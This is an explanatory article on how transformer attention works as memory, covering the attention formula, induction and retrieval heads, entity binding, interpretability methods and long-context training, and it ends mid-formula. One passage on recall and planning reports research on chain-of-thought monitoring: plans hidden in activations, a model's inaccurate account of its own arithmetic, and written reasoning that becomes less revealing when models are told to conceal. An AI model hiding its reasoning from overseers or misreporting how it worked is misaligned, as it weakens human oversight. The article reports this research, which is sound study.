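# Memory, recall and multi-step planning in transformer attention models

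## What is attention, and in what sense is it a memory?

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. Its context window is the stretch of text, counted in tokens, that it can use at once. Attention is the operation that looks up information at earlier positions in that text and copies some of it to the current position.

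Recurrent networks, which dominated language modelling before 2017, compressed everything they had read into one running state. To use a name from page one on page three, the network had to preserve it through every update in between. Attention connects any two positions in a constant number of steps, however far apart they are. Its computation grows with the square of the text's length, because each layer compares every position with every other. Attention is a memory in the basic sense that earlier text remains available to the network without having to be squeezed into a single summary.

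### One token's path through a transformer

When a transformer processes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a lookup table first turns the last token, "is", into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

In each layer, attention heads work in parallel to bring in information from other positions. The layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small neural network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. For "Austin" to get the highest score, information about Dallas has to reach the position of "is", and attention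 is the only part of the network that can carry it there.

The residual stream is also a kind of store. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there unless another layer removes it. Space is limited, because the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space by writing the negative of what they read.

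### The attention formula

At every position, each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors. The query stands for what the current position needs. The key stands for what a position has to offer, and the value is the content it will pass on. To score a match, the head takes the dot product of a query and a key: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. In full:

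Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head outputs the weighted average of the values.

Suppose d is 64, and the current query has dot products of 32, 8, 8 and 0 with the keys of four earlier tokens. The current token also gets a score, which is left out here for simplicity. Dividing by √64, which is 8, gives scores of 4, 1, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 2.7 and 1, which total 61, so the weights are about 0.89, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02. The first token's score is only 3 points higher than the second's, but its weight is about 20 times as large. If each value were a single number, say 10, 2, 4 and 0, the head would return about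 9.2, which is mostly the first token's value with a little of the others mixed in.

Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with the number of entries in each vector, d. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, the first token in the example would outweigh the second by about 26 billion to one. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that a softmax this lopsided makes the gradient, which training uses to adjust the model's parameters, almost zero.

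A language model also needs a causal mask. Before the softmax, the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Each position can then attend only to itself and earlier positions.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Each head produces one weighted average per position, so models use many heads. The 2017 transformer had eight in each attention layer. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head's work splits into two separable parts. The query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what the head copies from those positions and how that changes the residual stream at the destination.

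*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model. In a poem, one head attends from the end of the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". On the QK side, a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. (A feature is a direction or sparse unit in the model's activations that stands for one recognisable concept.) The rhyme therefore determines where the head attends, but the OV side copies only the line break, reading one and promoting another as the next token.

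*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the general rule that high attention scores arise when features in the query and the key line up. Induction heads and retrieval heads both rely on this rule. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, while a retrieval head copies a needed passage from far back in the context.

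Splitting the work this way can cause errors. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither circuit depends on all three words together.

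The attention mechanism described so far does not account for the order of the tokens. The dot product of a query and a key is the same whether the two tokens are neighbours or a thousand words apart. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position signal, made of sine and cosine waves, to each embedding. Most current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product, the absolute positions cancel, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

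The pairs turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. With four pairs and the usual settings, the fastest completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 6,300. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites findings that the slowest pairs carry meaning more than position, since they barely turn over ordinary distances. Tokens with matching content can therefore score well at almost any distance from each other.

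### Training, and writing things down

Most of a language model's training is next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens rather than its own output, which is called teacher forcing. If the training text reads "the cat sat on the mat", the model has to predict "mat" after "the cat sat on the", even if it would have written "the cat slept" on its own. Because the causal mask stops each position from using later tokens, the model can be trained on every position in the text with one forward pass.

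A model in use has no correct text to rely on, so each token it produces is added to the input before it runs again. Developers use this loop by having models write out their reasoning before the answer, which is called chain of thought. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, compares it to a scratchpad for keeping track of ideas.

### Three kinds of memory

A running transformer draws on its weights, a cache of what it has read, and text it has written. These behave very differently, though people often call all three "memory".

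The weights hold what the model learned in training, such as the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Elhage and colleagues note that even a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token from the current one alone, can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The weights stay fixed while the model answers a question, so they cannot record anything the user has just typed.

The KV cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and serves as the model's working memory of its input. Because the causal mask prevents a new token from changing the keys and values of the tokens before it, the software can compute them once and keep them for every later token to attend to. The cache grows with each token.

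The cache is more like annotated notes than a transcript. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They found that some heads copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads looked for a name with that mark. However, each entry contains only what the model computed when it first read that part of the text. If a later sentence reveals that a passing detail was important, the model cannot revise the old entry and can only look at it with a new query.

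Text that the model has written is a memory for a different reason. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers or across to later positions, but never back down, so layer 5 cannot use a result that first appears in layer 60, either at that position or at any later one. If the model writes the result as a token, that token enters at the first layer, and every layer can then use it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning in a transformer must pass through the chain of thought at some point. This channel is narrow because each step reduces a vector of perhaps thousands of numbers to one token.

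Looped language models extend this limit by running the same stack of layers several times for each token, feeding the output of the last layer back into the first. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) calculate effective depth by multiplying the number of layers by the number of loops. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance with 48 layers and four loops, has an effective depth of 192. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses a looped design, but a month later Wang and colleagues still treated this as speculation.

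### How researchers look inside a model

Attention weights are easy to display, and for a while researchers relied heavily on these visualizations. They show where a head attended, but not whether the output depended on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field moved to interventions, which can establish cause and effect.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. To test whether the activations at the start of a line of verse contain the line's last word, researchers would record activations over many lines, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it, and a powerful enough probe may be computing the answer rather than reading it from the activations.

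Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero, and measures what changes. A drop in performance is evidence that the component mattered for that input. If performance doesn't drop, the component may still have mattered, because other heads can compensate. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of heads to change the prediction. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads to prevent this compensation, they needed fewer than half as many. Narrow tests can also miss some of what a head does. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had described as measuring line width, and found that it also joins the pieces of long words and of years such as 1776.

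Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, to see whether the output changes accordingly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did something close to this with the Dallas prompt. They suppressed the Texas features and put in California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is strong evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, at least on the prompts they tested, but it does not explain how the model got from Dallas to Texas.

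Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards a chosen concept, or subtracts one to push it away. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only where the heads used them to compute attention scores, the model began to predict generic aunts' names. Steering shows what a concept can do to the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the concept normally does, because the steering is often unnaturally strong. Lindsey and colleagues had to apply the synonym features at six times their ordinary strength to turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym.

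Transcoder features address the problem that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder replaces the MLP layers and is trained to reproduce their output with a much larger set of units, few of them active at any time. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million such features and drew graphs of how they influence one another. For the Dallas prompt, the graph contains both the two-step route through Texas and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Because the graphs describe the replacement, they are hypotheses about the real model until an intervention confirms them. They gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. They also took the attention patterns as given, so they didn't explain why a head attended to particular positions. Kamath and colleagues later explained much of this by breaking each attention score down into pairs of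 query and key features.

### Recall and planning

A baker who looks back at the recipe to check how much sugar to add is using recall, looking up information when it is needed. Another baker plans by taking the butter out of the fridge in the morning so that it will be soft for the afternoon's cake. Here the goal shapes an earlier step. Both bakers use the same recipe, and their cakes may be identical.

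The same goes for a model writing a rhyme. It might reach the end of the line and only then look back for a sound to match, or it might choose the last word before starting the line and pick the other words to lead up to it. We can't tell from the finished line which happened.

This matters for overseeing a model by reading what it writes. An overseer can read the input that a model recalls from, but a plan that exists only in the activations can't be read this way until it takes effect. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the chain of thought may still reveal such plans: a model may need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, and it may tend to do so on easier ones anyway. They consider the tendency less reliable than the need. A model's account of its reasoning can also be wrong, even when it looks sincere. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36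 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Internally, it had estimated the sum's rough size and computed the last digit in parallel, then combined the two.

The need to write things out also appears to be shrinking. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Looping could contribute to this, but the evidence is mixed. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang found that extra loops made the written reasoning less revealing on some tasks when they told the model to conceal what it was relying on. They found no sign that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than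 ordinary ones of similar size or depth, although the open models available to them were small.

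## How does a model find and copy something from far back in its input?

If a contract names the supplier on page 1, a model summarising page 40 may need that name. An attention head has to give a high weight to the right position among tens of thousands, and the model then has to copy the name from there. Researchers best understand the simplest case, where a repeated word helps the model find the right position.

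### Induction heads

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then studied them in 34 transformers of different sizes.

Suppose the input is "A B C D A", with one token per letter. B followed A last time, so B is a good guess for the next token. Predicting it takes two heads in different layers:

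1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends one step back and copies information about A into B's residual stream. The stream there now carries two facts: this token is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A produces a query that matches keys marked "preceded by A". The key at B has that mark, so B's position gets most of the weight.
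3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, which raises the score of B as the next token.

One attention layer isn't enough for a model to reach a second A and copy the B that followed the first. In the first layer, the key at B reflects only B itself, so a query from the second A can't pick it out. The query could match the earlier A, but the causal mask prevents that position from holding any information about what came next.

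Once the model has written B, the same two heads find the earlier B and make C, the token that followed it, more likely. By repeating this step, they can reproduce whole passages. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they make "sat" more likely, then "on", and so on through "the mat".

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in larger models using repeated sequences of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. Word statistics learned in training don't help with random tokens, so the prediction has to come from the context.

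Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads, which form abruptly early in training, account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as a model's improvement as it reads more text, and measured it by how much better the model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In small models without MLPs, removing the heads greatly reduced this improvement. For large models, the evidence for this proposal is only correlational.

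### Matches that aren't exact

Most useful lookups don't involve an exact repeat. Luger and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. Some match a word with its translation or opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

A head can also copy something more abstract than a token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe concept-level induction heads, which attend to the ends of words that span several tokens and copy the whole word's meaning. These heads handle tasks such as translating single words, while token-level heads handle tasks that require verbatim copying, such as repeating nonsense. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have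 copied word for word.

### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that copy over long distances. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long unrelated text and asks the model about it. They hid, for example, a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

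For each token of the answer, they checked where each head's highest attention weight fell. If it fell on a token in the needle, and the model was writing that same token, they counted the token as copied by that head. The head's retrieval score is then:

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

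Between 45 and 73% of heads scored zero, depending on the model. About 3 to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head, though Wu and colleagues summarise the share as under 5%. Versions of a model with chat training or a longer context window used mostly the same retrieval heads as the original.

Masking the top 50 of these heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. When only the strongest heads were masked, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. Masking more of them led it to give a fluent but invented answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

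Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on more realistic tasks. In a Mistral 7B model, it lowered the score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%. It made little difference on standard knowledge and maths tests when the model answered directly, presumably because the answers came from its weights. Masking hurt considerably more when the model wrote out a chain of thought on those tests, because the model then has to keep retrieving information from the question and its own earlier steps.

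### Attention sinks

When a word appears for the first time, an induction head has no earlier occurrence to match. Softmax still makes the head's attention weights add up to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Trained models handle this with attention sinks, tokens that receive the spare weight and add little to the head's output. The most common sink is the first token of the input, which every later position can attend to.

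Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured every head in Mistral-7B and found that about 60% of all attention went to sinks, broadly defined to include line breaks and the first 64 tokens of each text. When Oskin spread the weight that a head gave to sinks evenly over the 64 most recent tokens, noise from irrelevant tokens made the model do worse than it did with the head removed entirely, at least in the two layers tested.

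Sinks also help distinguish two kinds of recall failure. In the needle tests, Wu and colleagues found that when an intact model invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token. When it copied the wrong part of the text, the heads were active but attending to the wrong place.

### Finding a passage without copying it

The retrieval score counts only exact copying. Suppose a report says "The committee adjourned at dusk", and someone asks whether the meeting ended in the evening. A model that answers "yes" has used the passage without copying it, so a head that located the passage would score zero. The same problem arises whenever a model paraphrases a passage or reasons from it.

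Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by their attention while the model reads the question. For each token in the question, they added up the head's attention to all the tokens in the relevant passage, then averaged these sums. This method requires knowing which passage is relevant, but not what the answer is. They needed only 70 examples, taken from a test of questions about long chat histories.

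In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 by copying score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads caused a much smaller drop. This is surprising because the copying heads were chosen using the needle test. Perhaps only a few heads can locate a passage, while many can copy it once the model has located it.

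A model can locate the right passage and still answer incorrectly. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a path through a long list of links by finding the one link that led onward at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy per step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, although they gave it less attention in absolute terms. Ye and colleagues then used these heads to pick out important tokens and increased every head's attention to them. This improved results on two harder long-context benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms, which suggests that the model had often found the right information without fully using it.

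### Keeping facts attached to the right entity

Suppose a text says "Ann has the key. Bob has the map." To answer "What does Bob have?", the model must connect Bob with the map rather than the key. Researchers call this binding.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models link related words using tags called binding IDs. If a text pairs Ann with a key and Bob with a map, the model adds one vector to the activations for "Ann" and "key", and a different vector to those for "Bob" and "map". To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the object with Bob's tag.

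Researchers tested whether LLaMA-30B uses internal tags to match people with countries. They gave it short texts, one of which places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Normally, the model named the right city at least 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the tags on the two countries, accuracy fell to 0% for the first person and 3% for the second, because the model now gave each person the other's city. When they swapped the tags on the people as well, accuracy recovered to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors instead made almost no difference. This is strong causal evidence that the model uses tags, but only for texts with two pairs.

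Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters combine three methods to retrieve items from longer lists. The positional method uses order, so if Bob is in the second sentence, the model retrieves the object from the second sentence. The lexical method uses the name itself, because the model's internal state at the word "map" contains information about Bob, which a question about Bob can match.

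The lexical method fails for "Who has the map?" because "map" comes after "Bob", and the causal mask stops the position of "Bob" from containing information about later words. Models then use what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the reflexive method, in which an earlier step retrieves a pointer to "Bob" and a later step follows that pointer to the name.

In a list of 20 groups, the positional method worked well at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There, the positional signal spread to neighbouring groups, so on its own it would often retrieve a neighbour's object. For a small Gemma model, the predictions of a formula that combined all three methods had a similarity of 0.95 out of 1 to the model's own. A formula based on position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 from treating every answer as equally likely.

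In real texts, each person also has several attributes, which can change. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a grid-like arrangement in the activations, with a cell for each combination of entity and relation, such as what Ann owns or where she lives. If Ann gives the key to Bob, the model has to update the binding. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) traced this updating in Gemma and Llama models to a small set of attention heads, which pass on the updated binding and use it when the model is asked a question.

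The model seems to recall who has what by looking back to where the input stated it, rather than by keeping a running record. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes a test in which two entities each had their own colours. At the target entity's position, a probe could read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences.

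A model can store a copy of a fact without using it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", Qwen3-32B also stores Alice's trait at Bob's tokens, in a separate form reserved for the previous entity. When they used activation patching to change the trait at Alice's tokens, the model changed its answer about whether anyone was tall. Changing the copy at Bob's tokens had almost no effect. The model did use the copy of Alice's name at Bob's tokens to answer "Who came after Alice?", which is induction with people in place of tokens.

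This limitation causes errors when a single word has two bindings, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance when asked who prepares what, and much larger open models often answered incorrectly. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly even when facts shared a sentence, so newer models may have a better way of binding.

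The number of bindings a model can recall is also limited. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave small open models lists of pairs and measured how long the list could get before recall fell halfway to chance. Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, this capacity grew with the number of parameters to the power of 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised it by about three quarters. But size alone didn't determine capacity in a coarser test of larger models. The older Pythia family recalled only 3 to 6 pairs at every size from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's maximum of 24. The first test, which was more precise, found no clear effect of training method after accounting for size, but it included few modern models.

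### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues call their way of breaking an attention score down into feature pairs QK attribution. They write the residual stream at each of the two positions as a sum of features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (contribution of query feature i matched with key feature j)

The largest terms show which matches drew the head's attention.

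Kamath and colleagues applied this to a version of the Aunt Sally prompt in which the aunt is called Mary Sue. The prompt breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". One large term in the attention score matched "Mary" with "token after Mary", as in textbook induction. Another matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle on both the query and key sides. The heads also gave names higher scores whatever the query. The score therefore combined several partial clues, and the textbook account covers only one of them.

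Besides retrieving information, some heads detect whether two concepts match. When Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow, "concordance" heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together. If the colour is red, different heads, called "discordance" heads, attend to "banana". Kamath and colleagues changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No" by replacing the yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries. They found no clear evidence that the model first retrieved a banana's colour and then compared it with the colour in the question.

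Kamath and colleagues found a head that helps Haiku with multiple-choice questions, but like the line-width head, it also does other things. When Luger and colleagues looked at its behaviour on ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to retrieve whatever the model had marked as relevant, such as the sentiment of a review or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour but aren't sure.

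The word at a position also doesn't always explain why a head attends to it. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in a story about Zambia. An earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of "a", and the later head was responding to the contrast between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

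The signals that direct a head's attention also vary between prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced how small models predict the recipient in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In GPT-2, the signals depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia they depended more on the wording. An automated method found recognisable meanings for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

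QK attribution explains the score between two positions, but it doesn't fully explain the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In a long input, there may be thousands of them. Luger and colleagues note that there is less research on heads that often attend over long distances than on other heads.

### What heads do most of the time

The research above mostly starts with a task and finds the heads that perform it. Oskin instead counted what all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B do on ordinary prose, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Leaving out sinks, Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve operations, plus a remainder for distant function words. Grouped more broadly, the shares were:

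| Where the attention went | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching brackets and similar | 5.8% |
| Tokens that induction would pick out | 3.4% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, or the token before them | 2.5% |

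Few heads clearly specialized in one operation. The median head's most common operation accounted for 23% of its non-sink attention, and only one head in the model came close to performing a single operation. Names such as "induction head" therefore describe something a head can do, which may be a small part of what it usually does.

Induction and retrieval could still be important despite the census results. Novels rarely require copying a long passage word for word, and a head can determine an answer with a single lookup that barely affects an average. Oskin didn't remove any heads, whereas Wu and colleagues showed that removing a few can ruin recall. The results also depend on how finely the operations are divided. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads did almost entirely local work.

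Oskin also found 13 heads in the middle layers that were especially good at using distant text to predict the next word, and judged from their behaviour that they were the retrieval heads Wu and colleagues had described. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word, often selected by its meaning, and copy what followed it. In one novel, they completed "said the" with "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. Copying from the places these heads selected improved predictions by about 1.6 percentage points, while the best rule based on the text alone improved them by just under 1 point.

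At much longer distances, finding a passage seems to depend on the question sharing a word with it. Oskin hid an item in a long text along with three similar decoys. When the question used the item's own name, models answered correctly about nine times in ten, even with the item 32,000 tokens back in Mistral-7B or 128,000 tokens back in Llama-3.1-70B. When the question only described the item, they did at least as well if it was 1,000 tokens back but almost always failed at the longer distances. For example, a question about "the pet" would not find a distant passage about "the cat". Oskin tested open models from 2023 and 2024, so this may not hold for the strongest current ones. The tested models could still answer from a description if they first wrote down the item's name, because they could then search for that word.

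## What must training supply for long-range recall?

A language model's only training signal is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. No label marks which earlier token to look up, but the model learns recall because attending to earlier tokens sometimes lowers the loss.

### How lookup emerges from prediction

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeats the name "Dursleys", which a model reads as several tokens, including "urs" and "leys". When the model reaches the second "urs", any attention to the earlier "leys" makes the correct next token a little more probable. Training then strengthens the query and key features that produced the match. Because few texts mention the Dursleys but nearly all repeat something, the adjustments that accumulate over training are those that work for any repeated sequence.

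Olsson and colleagues found that in models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 1 to 2% of the way through a large model's training. Over the same period, the gap between how well the model predicted the 500th token and the 50th grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The change appeared as a bump in the overall loss curve, where the loss briefly fell faster.

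The models became much better at predicting "leys" in later mentions of the Dursleys, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Lookup improves predictions overall only if the text usually repeats itself.

The jump may be abrupt because an induction head is of little use without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues tested this by blending each token's key with the previous token's key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. The jump then appeared in one-layer models, where it normally never occurs, and came earlier in deeper models.

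### Data that favour lookup

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied how much repetition a model needs. They trained 60 small two-layer models on artificial text based on real word-pair statistics, and varied two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the sequence. Reliability is the chance that the same token follows as last time. Induction heads formed only when both were high enough, and reliability mattered more than twice as much. The fitted boundary was:

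reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The same continuation has to follow a repeated token about 37% of the time if one token in ten is a repeat, and about 89% of the time if only one in a hundred is.

Repetition alone did not produce induction heads. By the main measure, none formed when each token was independent of the one before it, even at the highest repetition rates. Near the boundary, they formed only in text that had both a few very common words among many rare ones, as natural language does, and groups of words that behave alike.

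Items that recur in bursts are especially good for teaching lookup. A minor character's name might appear fifty times in one novel and nowhere else, so storing facts about that character in the weights would rarely help, while looking back a few pages would help often. Chan and colleagues (2022), whose work Aoyama and colleagues review, found this effect in image classification. Burstiness and labels whose meaning changed both led models to learn labels from the context rather than memorise them. Models became good at both context learning and memorisation only when a few labels were common and many were rare.

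Aoyama and colleagues could also predict when induction heads would form from the number of sequences in each training batch (B) and the number of tokens in each sequence (C):

updates needed ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Longer sequences reduced the number of updates needed, partly because they contain more repeats. No induction heads formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. But longer sequences also make each lookup harder, because there are more wrong positions to choose from. In a task that isolates this difficulty, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that longer contexts delayed learning.

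### Why ordinary text teaches little about distant lookup

Most words are predictable from the last few sentences. Even when a name first appeared 30 pages ago, the text has often repeated it since, so the model can copy it from somewhere closer. The few tokens that depend on distant text contribute little to a loss averaged over all tokens. Developers also do most pretraining on short sequences to save computation, and a model that sees 4,096 tokens at a time gets no training in recall over longer distances.

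Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, therefore used LongPPL, which scores a model only on tokens that depend on distant text. To find these tokens, a reference model predicts each token twice, once from the full context and once from only a local chunk of 4,000 tokens. A token counts if its loss is below 2 with the full context and rises by more than 2 with only the chunk. That makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable with the full context as with the chunk. LongPPL is e raised to the tested model's average loss on the selected tokens, so lower is better.

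Models with similar training loss can differ greatly in recall. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data, then extended their context windows in the same way. The models' scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens. Training loss at the end of the extension explained only 6% of the variation in these scores.

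### Long-context continued pretraining

The usual remedy is to continue next-token training on longer sequences once the model has learned from short ones. The task stays the same, but more of the predictions depend on distant text.

Training must supply documents long enough to fill the new window. In Qiao and colleagues' training mix, documents of at least 32,000 tokens made up 35% of the data when the window was 32,000 tokens, and 50% when they extended it to 128,000. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 75% long documents, mostly web pages, books and scientific papers, and 25% short text to preserve the model's other abilities. Long documents don't always contain long-range dependence, though. In a long catalogue of unrelated products, for example, earlier entries help little in predicting later ones. In *From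 Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) cite work that addresses this by using attention patterns to select data according to the distance between passages that depend on each other.

Most developers also change the RoPE base, the number that sets how fast the pairs rotate. With n pairs, pair i turns by base^(−i/n) radians per token, counting from i = 0. In the earlier example with four pairs, raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 lengthens the slowest pair's full turn from about 6,300 tokens to about 118,000 and leaves the fastest pair's unchanged. Without this change, long distances would rotate the slow pairs to angles that had not occurred in training. Qiao and colleagues used bases of 10,000, 500,000 and 5 million for windows of 4,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

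To measure what the extra training achieves, they trained 109 combinations of model size, short-context tokens and long-context tokens, and fitted this formula:

log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^β_s + B_l/D_l^β_l + C

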